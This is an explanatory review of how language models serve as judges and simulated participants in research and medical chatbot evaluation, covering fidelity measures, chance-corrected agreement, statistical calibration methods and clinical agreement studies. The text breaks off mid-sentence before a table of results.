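# How well language models stand in for people as judges and as simulated participants

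## Two ways a language model can replace a person

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Researchers and companies now use these models as judges or simulators in studies that once needed people. A model judge reads a piece of text, usually the output of another AI system, and scores, ranks or labels it in place of a human rater. The literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM is short for large language model. A simulator plays a person. It is called a simulated participant when it answers a survey or takes part in an experiment, a simulated user when it talks to an AI system under test, and a simulated patient when it plays someone who is ill.

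Both roles often appear in the same experiment. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK imagined themselves in medical situations and decided what to do. In one situation, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. A participant might type "My head really hurts" to a chatbot and ask for advice. In a simulated version of the trial, one model could play the student in place of a human participant, a second could give the advice, and a third could read and score the conversation in place of a human judge.

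### From scenario to score

Someone first has to write the case. For the Oxford trial, three doctors drafted ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the plausible diagnoses. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives most of this work to a model. It is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, for AI agents that answer patients' questions, book appointments and request prescriptions. A program draws a condition, a severity, an age group and other attributes from weighted lists, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 expands these into a patient record and a short story about why the patient is making contact. The first person the model replaces is therefore the doctor who writes cases. Because the program draws most attributes independently, some of the patients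 are impossible, such as a pregnant patient whose sex is male. The team kept these, about 2% of 1,200 cases, to test whether an agent would notice.

The persona prompt tells the model whom to play, what that person knows and how they speak. It replaces a volunteer or a standardised patient, a trained person who plays a patient from a script. *PatientAgentBench* has six personality types, from cooperative to confused, and each sets the level of seven traits such as patience and health literacy. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that run on WhatsApp in India, Kenya and South Africa. It keeps the persona (lasting traits) separate from the scenario (the current problem), so the same hurried parent can ask about a child's stiff neck or a routine matter. Its instructions also had to tell simulated users to push back and play down symptoms, because they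 are unrealistically cooperative by default.

The simulated student then writes an opening message, the system under test replies, and the two continue taking turns. Each model sees only part of the information. In *PatientAgentBench*, the agent has the medical record but not the patient's story or personality, so it has to ask questions. The patient sees the agent's replies but not its bookings or look-ups.

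People end a conversation when they are satisfied, bored or frightened enough to call an ambulance, but a simulation needs a stopping rule. Vatanparvar and colleagues allow up to 15 turns and tell the simulated patient to send a termination signal once its request is resolved. Mittal and colleagues allow 10, and the conversation also ends if the chatbot hands over to a clinician. In *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of models that explain discharge instructions to hospital patients, a conversation cannot count as complete before 10 turns, and one that reaches 100 without a natural close counts as an error. The ten-turn minimum rules out closing the app after the second reply, as a student in real pain might well do.

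The last step is scoring the conversations. *PatientAgentBench* uses a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge applies to each answer, with 102 criteria in six groups. For the headache, the relevant criteria cover whether the agent asked targeted questions before acting and whether the care it recommended fits the severity. Clinicians reviewed the criteria, but language models do the scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each read the conversation, the agent's actions and the full case, then give a mark from 1 to 5 in each group, and the program averages the two models' marks. As a check, eight clinicians scored a sample of only 75 of the 12,000 conversations. A sample like that can also be used to correct the models' scores statistically.

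Studies differ in how many human roles they give to models. *What Limits LLM-based Human Simulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has models generate the behaviour while people design the setting, write the rules and validate the results. Newer pipelines give models more of this work. In *SIM-UT*, one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both wrote the user's messages and judged the conversations, although clinical practitioners reviewed the findings. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash plays the patient, and two other models check whether its replies agree with the case record. Its accuracy on these checks was 97.9% and 98.9%, which is good evidence that the simulated patient keeps to the case record but no evidence that a person with the same illness would talk that way.

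### Reasons for the substitution

The first reasons to use a model in place of a person are cost and speed. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of model judges in healthcare, describes a study in which a model assessed a clinical summary in 22 seconds and physicians took about ten minutes. In another study it describes, clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements. At ten minutes each, the 12,000 conversations in *PatientAgentBench* would take one clinician 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, and the benchmark's users would have to pay for that work again with every new set of models. Mittal and colleagues report that a round of simulated testing took a few hours, where manual testing would have taken weeks, if not months. Their lead authors work at UserTrace, a simulation company, so they have an interest in the comparison, but simulated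 testing is almost certainly faster.

Simulated participants also let an experimenter repeat the same conversation many times. A simulated patient can discuss a headache with a chatbot as if for the first time on every run, which a person cannot do. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, used repeated conversations with simulated customers to measure consistency. An agent built on GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail requests on a single attempt, but had only about a 25% chance of succeeding on all of eight attempts at the same request.

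Privacy is another reason to use simulation, particularly in medicine. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) recommends synthetic interactions where real data are scarce or private. Simulation also spares patients some risk. In *SIM-UT*, the Kenyan chatbot first gave the correct urgent advice to a simulated woman who was bleeding 18 weeks into pregnancy. When she suggested that the bleeding had stopped and that sex had caused it, the chatbot replied that light spotting was usually not a problem. The developers could fix this error without the test having harmed anyone.

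### Where the practice came from

Simulated users are older than language models. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes two early kinds. An agenda-based simulator, like the one Schatzmann and Young published in 2009, starts with a randomly generated goal and keeps a stack of things still to say, which it updates after each turn. The other kind learns its behaviour from data, an approach that goes back to 1997. The survey identifies the gap between simulator and human as the major limitation of training dialogue systems with simulated users. These early simulators mostly chose from a short list of actions, and Balog and Zhai regard the removal of that restriction by language models as the decisive change.

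In survey research, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, took the backgrounds of thousands of real respondents to US surveys, wrote each as a first-person paragraph, and had the language model GPT-3 continue it with answers. They called the result a "silicon sample". By 2025 the published version had more than 1,300 citations, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025).

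A year later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presented the first systematic study of model judges, comparing GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers with thousands of human votes. In 2024, benchmarks for agents began to use simulated people. *τ-bench* had GPT-4 play airline and retail customers, following instructions that the agent could not see. A program, rather than a model judge, compared the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the correct one and checked the agent's replies for required facts. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) used a model for every role: one played the patient, one played the doctor, one returned test results, and a moderator compared the doctor's diagnosis with the correct one.

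The models in all four works are long out of date, and their scores are now of historical interest, but one observation from *AgentClinic* is still relevant. With the same GPT-4 doctor, diagnostic accuracy was 52% when GPT-4 played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. The gaps are small relative to the reported margin of about three points on each figure, but they raise the possibility that a doctor's score partly depends on which model plays the patient.

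### Three questions about fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a model's judgements or behaviour match those of the people it replaces, on a stated measure. Stating the measure matters because studies of simulated people have used at least three different ones, and readers easily mistake success on one for success on another.

One test is whether people can tell the model's output from a human's. Argyle and colleagues showed readers short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans. The readers attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to humans. Later models do better still in conversation. *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people took GPT-4.5 for a human in 73% of cases. In the headache example, the test would be whether a doctor could tell the simulated student's messages from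 a real student's.

A simulated participant should match what people do, both on average and in spread. Checking this requires human data from the same task, because a convincing style is not evidence of a match. Ten simulated patients who all rate their pain at 5 out of 10 have the same average as five people who say 2 and five who say 8, but a chatbot that talks only to the simulated patients will never encounter one in severe pain. Taillandier and colleagues also report that model agents vary less than human participants. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers one explanation. When asked directly how a population's answers divide, a model could give the correct split of 70 to 30, but repeatedly asking it for a single answer, which is the usual way to build a simulated sample, did not reproduce that split.

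A simulated participant can also be judged by whether it leads to the same conclusion about the system tested as a real one would. A hospital choosing between two chatbots wants simulated patients to point to the chatbot that would serve human patients better. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), an earlier book by Balog and Zhai, calls the ability to predict a system's performance with real users the ultimate measure of a simulator. Simulated patients could pass this test even if they sounded stilted. If they raised both chatbots' scores by ten points, the ranking would stay the same, which is one reason to accept the argument in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) that a simulator need not be perfect to be useful. Patients who sounded fluent could still fail, for instance by volunteering every symptom and so hiding a chatbot's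 failure to ask. The evidence so far is mixed. *SimulatorArena* (2025) presents simulated users as an effective low-cost substitute, but Bean and colleagues found that simulated results tracked human ones only weakly, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that the two kinds of user expose different faults in an agent.

### Judging formats, the human ceiling and chance

Model judges raise the same measurement problem, and the judging format affects it. The model can score one answer on its own (pointwise judging) or choose the better of two (pairwise judging). Pairwise judging requires many more comparisons as the number of systems grows, since ten systems make 45 pairs, but Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores may miss slight differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Either format can use a rubric. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical conversations,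 collects scores from 0 to 5 on five criteria and also a strict ranking, which doesn't have to match the scores.

A rubric's overall score can be high even when an important mark is low. *PatientAgentBench* gives clinical safety the largest weight, 2.0 out of a total of 8.3, but a conversation with the lowest mark for safety and the highest for everything else would still average 4.04 out of 5. Vatanparvar and colleagues say that their overall score is not a safety gate and that users should inspect safety separately.

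Researchers test a model judge by comparing its marks with human marks. People disagree with one another, so the right target is the human ceiling rather than perfect agreement. The human ceiling is the level of agreement people reach among themselves, or with their own earlier answers on a retest. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, and the raters agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

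A model can exceed this ceiling without judging better than people do. Suppose each rater gives the majority's verdict 90% of the time and, at random, the opposite verdict the other 10%. Two such raters agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a judge that always gives the majority verdict agrees with each of them 90% of the time. The judge's agreement is higher only because it avoids the raters' random departures from the majority. The ceiling also varies with the material. In one study that Genovese and colleagues review, agreement among clinicians ranged from 66.6% to 88.5%, depending on the kind of statement they were checking.

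Raw agreement has a further weakness, which is that some of it is luck. The judges in *PatientAgentBench* came within one point of the clinicians' average on 79–93% of conversations, about as often as clinicians did with one another, or more often. Yet two people picking marks from 1 to 5 blindly would land within one point of each other 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

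κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If a doctor and a model judge each pass 85% of answers to the headache question and their verdicts are unrelated, both will pass the same answer 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and both will fail it 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15), so chance agreement is 74.5%. If they actually agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If each had passed only half the answers, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A judge that passed every answer would agree with this doctor 85% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

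Kappa is hard to interpret when one verdict is rare, as a verdict of dangerous advice usually is. Chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements can lower kappa considerably. Genovese and colleagues describe a study of medical answers in which at least two of three experts chose the same label 95.8% of the time, but a related chance-corrected measure was modest because the severe labels were so rare. Both numbers are correct, but readers need to know how often each rater says "fail" to interpret them.

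## The statistical conditions for replacing human answers

Agreement, whether or not it is corrected for chance, measures how well a model matches people on individual verdicts. Most studies need a number computed from many verdicts or answers, such as a chatbot's pass rate, the difference between two chatbots' scores or the effect of rewording a survey question. A model that usually agrees with people can still get that number wrong. To replace people, its answers must produce the same number that human answers would, within a margin of error that the researcher can state.

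### Informal validation and calibration

Researchers usually justify replacing people with a model by running it on questions that people have already answered and finding that the averages look similar. They then use the model alone on new questions. Jessica Hullman criticised this practice in a December 2025 article, *Validating language models as study participants*, and in the paper behind it, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), which calls it heuristic validation. The evidence may also be an effect in the same direction, a high correlation, or readers who cannot tell the two sets of answers apart. The alternative is calibration, in which the researcher collects human answers to a sample of the same questions, measures the model's error on that sample and adjusts the final estimate for it.

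Matching human results on old questions is weaker evidence than it seems that a model can replace people on new ones. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues describe, covering 156 published experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Checking only the effects that were significant in people would have made the models look ready to use.

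Drawing on econometric work by Ludwig and colleagues, the paper sets out two conditions under which model answers can replace human ones. The first is that the model's training data did not include the study's questions or similar ones. A model trained on accounts of a famous experiment may reproduce its result and then fail on a new one. Few researchers check for this. In one review of 53 studies, only one compared models with people on scenarios that were new to the model. The developers of the largest models don't publish their training data, so a researcher who wants to rule out this problem has to use a model with open data or a study that postdates the model's training. A partial workaround is to define a finite set of scenarios and test the model on a random sample of them, which gives a fair estimate of its accuracy on that set even if it has memorised some.

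The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the analysis compares. If they are related, the estimate can be biased even when the model's answers correlate very highly with people's. Suppose supporters of two political parties give the same amount to a charity, $50 on average, with a standard deviation of $20. A model predicts every gift exactly, except that it adds $3 for one party and subtracts $3 for the other. Its errors average zero and its predictions have a 0.99 correlation with the real gifts, but they show a $6 gap between the parties that does not exist. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, which the paper cites, labels that were 90% accurate caused the same problem. A regression using those labels gave an estimate that was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

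Adding more simulated participants does not bring the model's average closer to the human one. Ten thousand answers to a yes/no question give a margin of error of about one percentage point, but that margin is around the model's average, which may be eight points from the human average. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, argues that such answers are not draws from a human population, and that they vary less than human answers would, which makes the margin narrower still. Madden recommends generating each simulated person independently, registering a human baseline in advance and checking accuracy separately for each subgroup. The subgroup check would have caught the error in the charity example, where the overall average was perfect.

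Nobody can verify the condition about errors without human answers to the new study, and a researcher who had enough of those would not need the model. Hullman and colleagues therefore accept informal validation for exploratory work, such as choosing which of many designs to try on people, but not for confirming a hypothesis. That seems right, though pilots often look for small effects, where even a small bias can lead a researcher to pick the wrong design. To confirm a hypothesis, the researcher needs some human answers, and the remaining problem is how to use them well.

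### Correcting a judge with known error rates

The simplest correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges that pass or fail each answer. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of truly good answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of truly bad answers it fails.

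Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and give it 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 600 are good. It passes 540 of the good answers (0.90 × 600) and, wrongly, 80 of the 400 bad ones (0.20 × 400). The observed pass rate is therefore 62%, although the true rate is 60%. In general:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

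true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.42 / 0.70, which is 60%.

The error here is two points, but its size and direction depend on how good the chatbot is. With the same judge, a chatbot whose true rate is 20% would score 34%, and one whose true rate is 90% would score 83%. The judge overestimates the weak system and underestimates the strong one, which shrinks the gap between them from 70 points to 49. Its errors cancel out only when the true rate is two-thirds.

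In practice the researcher has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also marked, which adds uncertainty. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a poor judge magnifies every error in the estimates. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that passes 30% of answers. Even if this judge marks an unlimited number of answers, the researcher needs about 200 human-marked answers to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

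Those 200 human marks could also have measured the pass rate directly, without a judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the direct one. That threshold applies when the true pass rate is 50%, where the judge has its greatest advantage. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Whether a judge meets it also depends on the task, since the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini did so on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

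### When the judge's errors differ between systems

Researchers often want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every system they test, which works if the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. Suppose chatbot A is the one above, with a true rate of 60%. Chatbot B has a true rate of 55%, but it writes so confidently that the judge fails only 60% of its bad answers instead of 80%. The judge therefore passes 67.5% of B's answers (0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.40). Correcting B's score with the error rates measured on A raises it to 67.9%. The correction increases B's apparent lead over A from 5.5 points to almost eight, even though B is actually five points worse.

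Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found with real models that correcting a judge's scores can produce a confident result in the wrong direction if the correction assumes the same error rates for every model judged. The test used two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

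Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J for each system, and the difference between the two values, as a warning sign before anyone trusts a comparison. J is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. For Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. A comparison can still be wrong when this check finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma almost nine points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

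A judge's error rates can also vary within one system's answers, for instance between short and long ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in its estimate. An extended version lets these rates differ between regions of the outputs, but it needs reliable rates for each region.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another form of calibration does without error rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, and it works for ratings and survey answers as well as for pass or fail. It starts from an identity that holds for any model, however bad:

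human mean = model mean + mean of (human answer − model answer)

The researcher estimates the model's mean answer on a large sample, where model answers are cheap, and the difference between the human and model means on a small sample that both have answered. The sum of the two estimates the human mean. Suppose a model approves 70% of 10,000 chatbot replies. On 200 other replies drawn at random from the same pool, people approve 58% and the model approves 68%. The model's approval rate is ten points higher than people's on those 200 replies, so the estimated human approval rate is 70% + (58% − 68%) = 60%.

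This calculation doesn't assume that the model is accurate, but it does assume that the paired items come from the same population as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can be biased otherwise. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 would pass 41% of answers on an older, harder test where only 30% were good, an excess of 11 points. If the paired sample came from that test, subtracting 11 from the 62% observed on the new test would give 51%, when the truth is 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 60%, because it tolerates a change in the share of good answers as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference is the safer choice when the researcher can label a fresh random sample for each system. In Fiedler's biology comparison, an improved version of it did correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points instead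 of five.

### How much a model's answers are worth

The method also shows how much the model contributes. A poor model can make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone, because subtracting its answers adds noise. The remedy is to give the model a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean on paired sample + λ × (model mean on large sample − model mean on paired sample)

A weight of 1 gives the same result as before, 0.58 + (0.70 − 0.68) = 0.60, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. To find the best weight, write H for a human answer, M for the model's answer to the same item, and n for the number of pairs. With unlimited model answers, the large-sample mean has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is:

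[Var(H) − 2λ Cov(H, M) + λ² Var(M)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(H, M) / Var(M), where it equals Var(H) × (1 − r²) / n, and r is the correlation between human and model answers. The human sample alone would have a variance of Var(H) / n. Adding the model is therefore equivalent to multiplying the number of human participants by:

1 / (1 − r²)

The gain grows slowly as the correlation rises. A correlation of 0.36 gives a factor of 1.15, so 1,000 people with the model's answers give about as much precision as 1,150 people without them. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, and a factor of 2 requires a correlation of about 0.71. These factors already assume an unlimited number of model answers, so generating more cannot raise them.

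Hullman's article reports gains in effective sample size of only up to about 15%. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues started from 100 human answers to large social surveys and gained up to 14%. If these estimates had been simple averages, both figures would imply a correlation of around 0.35 between predicted and human answers.

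Better models should raise the correlation, but only up to a point, because people often answer the same question differently on different days and no model can predict that variation. People label text more consistently, so Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains there. They also warn that once a researcher has collected enough human answers to measure the model's bias reliably, those answers may already be enough to answer the research question. A 13% gain matters in an expensive health trial, but it may not justify the extra analysis in a cheap online survey.

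### The limit on label savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a model judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a new model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge's pass/fail verdicts are also right 90% of the time. In 1,000 answers, the model and the judge each make 100 mistakes. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and its own mistakes are 100 false alarms. Half of its 200 fail verdicts are still wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so by the formula above, each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. A judge that passed everything would also be right 90% of the time, but its verdicts would add no information. By the theorem, the squared correlation cannot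 exceed one half under these conditions, so each human label cannot be worth more than 2.

The result assumes that scores are pass or fail, people label a random sample, the correction method is unbiased, and the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. Under these conditions, it covers every correction method, not only prediction-powered inference. It also extends to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, but the proof for those judges covers only prediction-powered inference.

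The condition about relative ability is the most likely to fail, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it, and a strong judge may assess a much weaker model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the MT-Bench chatbot comparisons, the reduction with pass/fail verdicts stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the theorem depends on relative ability, so it applies equally to a 2026 model judging its peers.

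Dorner and colleagues also show that, without correction, a judge with a high agreement rate can still misrank systems. At 85% agreement, the figure Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4, a judge could score a system 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it could reliably rank two systems only if they were more than 30 points apart, and leading models usually differ by a few points. The judge can even rank systems in exactly the reverse order. Suppose it marks yes/no questions against its own answers, and every system tested correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers as an error, so the best system gets the lowest score.

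### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

A correction improves an estimate but does not show whether a model is good enough to join a panel of human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a yes-or-no test for this. It requires at least three people who have rated the same 50 to 100 items.

For example, three doctors rate chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, and a researcher wants to know whether a model can replace them. The researcher sets one doctor aside and checks, for each reply, whether the model or that doctor agrees more with the other two. If the model and the other two said "safe" and the doctor set aside said "unsafe", the model wins on that reply. Ties count for both sides. The model's score is the share of replies on which it won or tied, and the doctor's score is calculated the same way. The model beats that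 doctor if its score is significantly higher than the doctor's score minus a margin, which allows for the model being cheaper. The researcher repeats this for each doctor, adjusts for having run several tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of the doctors.

On nine of the ten datasets Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had appeared to exceed the human ceiling. Results also varied within a single task. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features of colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, so a single result for the whole task would have hidden a clinically important weakness.

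Calderon and colleagues allow a model to fall short of human raters by a margin of 0.1 when the raters are crowd-workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, on the grounds that experts are more expensive. A model can therefore pass against doctors while agreeing with their colleagues noticeably less often than a doctor does. That is reasonable for sorting research papers, but in medicine the most expensive raters are also those whose judgement matters most, so a hospital might well want the smallest margin. The procedure also favours the majority view by design, because a model that always predicts the majority's answer gets a perfect score.

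*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the procedure to the many datasets in which the same people do not rate every item. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's rating and recalculates how well the panel agrees. By default, the model passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings passed (35%), rising to 95 (47%) with each model's best prompt. About 100 items were often enough to determine whether a model passed.

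Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass the test while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, and they suggest testing each group separately where that matters. A pass also doesn't rule out the problem in Fiedler's comparison. A judge may resemble a typical rater overall and still be more lenient towards one of two chatbots, so a study comparing the chatbots needs a calibration sample from each.

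### Items with more than one reasonable rating

All of these methods take human ratings as the standard, but some items don't have a single right rating. If a chatbot tells someone with mild back pain to rest and see a doctor if it hasn't improved in two weeks, a careful rater could defend either yes or no when asked whether the reply is cautious enough. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues (2025) distinguish forced-choice questions, where the rater must pick yes or no, from response-set questions, where the rater can select every reasonable answer, including both.

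Forced choice loses information on such items. Suppose 100 raters split 50–50 on whether the back-pain reply is cautious enough. Half may be sure that it is and half sure that it isn't, or all of them may consider both answers reasonable and have picked one more or less at random. The forced-choice data are identical in both cases, and a judge that outputs "no" has a measured agreement of 50% in both, but it contradicts half the raters in the first case and nobody in the second.

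Calibration cannot fix this, because it moves the model's average towards the forced-choice average regardless of what that average measures. The correction by Lee and colleagues assumes that raters agree or that some rule has settled their disagreements. Collecting response sets for at least part of the human sample would show how many of a judge's apparent errors are answers that people would accept. It would also identify judges whose good scores come from matching arbitrary picks.

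### Agents too human to model

Matching human data is not the only purpose of a simulation. Social scientists also build simplified populations to find out why something happens, and for that purpose realism can be a drawback. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, make this argument with a thought experiment based on the Bass model, a standard account from 1969 of how new products spread. The model has one equation:

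share of people adopting this year = (p + q × share who already have it) × share who don't

The number p represents advertising, and q represents the influence of other people. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.15, 1% of the population adopts the product in the first year, and 4.25% adopts it in a year that starts with half the population owning it. If the curve steepens late, the cause is a higher q, because nothing else in the model could produce that change.

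A simulation could replace the Bass model's equation with 100 language-model consumers, among them Novy, who loves new gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them. One step of the Bass model is often a year, but a conversation lasts minutes, so either a single chat has to represent a year of influence or the simulation has to generate a vast amount of talk. Without instructions, Novy and Stony may discuss the weather or never reach a decision. If the researcher tells them to stick to the product and decide within ten turns, that partly scripts the result. A rule such as "buy after six advertisements" would make the decision clear, but the conversations would then serve no purpose. The agents also need a memory, and instructions that keep them in character while allowing them to change their minds.

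Each of these choices can alter the adoption curve, so a steeper curve might result from social influence, the wording of Stony's persona, the limit on turns or the way the memory selects past conversations. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such agents fall into an "uncanny valley", where they are too detailed to isolate a mechanism and too artificial to count as observations of people.

The paper includes no simulation, so its argument identifies a risk but does not measure it. A researcher could reply that people are complicated too, and that experimenters still learn about them by changing one thing at a time. The same method works on simulated consumers, and more cheaply. But it would first explain the language model's behaviour, and testing whether the explanation also held for people would require human data. The paper's objection is also much weaker when the aim is prediction. A company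 that only wants to know how many people will buy a product can calibrate the simulated consumers against a human sample and ignore how they reach their decisions.

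## Studies of agreement between model judges and human experts

In an agreement study, people and a model judge rate the same items, and the researcher compares how closely the model agrees with the people to how closely the people agree with each other. The result depends on who the people are and how the researcher turns their ratings into a reference, which may be one expert's ratings, a majority vote or a verdict reached after discussion.

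### From MT-Bench to clinical studies

In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models to the 80 questions of MT-Bench. The models ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, so many of the comparisons were easy. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time on closely matched models and nearly 100% on the most unequal pairs. The overall figure therefore depended partly on which models were compared. When raters who had disagreed with GPT-4 saw its judgement, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

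Medical researchers have since replaced students with clinicians and a single overall preference with separate criteria. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for these changes. Earlier research found that model judges agree more closely with laypeople than with experts, and a pooled figure can hide a failure on one criterion. For example, in a study that Genovese and colleagues review, a model judge of clinical summaries had a strong intraclass correlation with clinicians (0.818, where 1 is perfect), but that figure covered nine qualities, from accuracy to organisation.

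### Answers to real patients' questions

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a judge on questions that patients asked before and after surgery. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients at two Mayo Clinic sites had 1,285 exchanges with a chatbot that answers from approved educational material. Two doctors from a pool of three rated each exchange independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They used four categories, a good or bad answer for questions within the chatbot's remit and properly declining or wrongly engaging for questions outside it. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the same decision steps and was given relevant clinical guidance with each exchange.

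The judge chose the same category as the doctors in 93.1% of exchanges. About 53% agreement would be expected by chance, because most exchanges were good answers to questions within the chatbot's remit. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.852. The chatbot handled 71.1% of exchanges correctly according to the judge and 72.2% according to the doctors. The team had refined the judge's instructions on 132 questions written by doctors and did not change them afterwards, so tuning on the test cases cannot explain the agreement.

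In 50 of the 89 disagreements, the doctors accepted an answer that the judge marked as bad. Half of those answers were too general by the judge's standard, for instance about timing, and another ten gave stock emergency advice. The judge passed 35 of the 357 exchanges that the doctors considered wrong. If a hospital's doctors reviewed only the exchanges that the judge rejected, they would read 29% of the total and find 90% of the errors.

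### Accuracy, completeness and empathy

Agreement can vary a good deal between criteria, even with the same judges and the same answers. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, collected 400 questions about eye problems from YouTube comments and had four models answer them under several sets of instructions. Two other models judged each answer, and a third broke ties. A senior ophthalmologist and a resident, a doctor still training in the specialty, then rated 640 of the answers by the same criteria. The team chose this sample so that about half the answers were inaccurate according to the judges. The kappas were:

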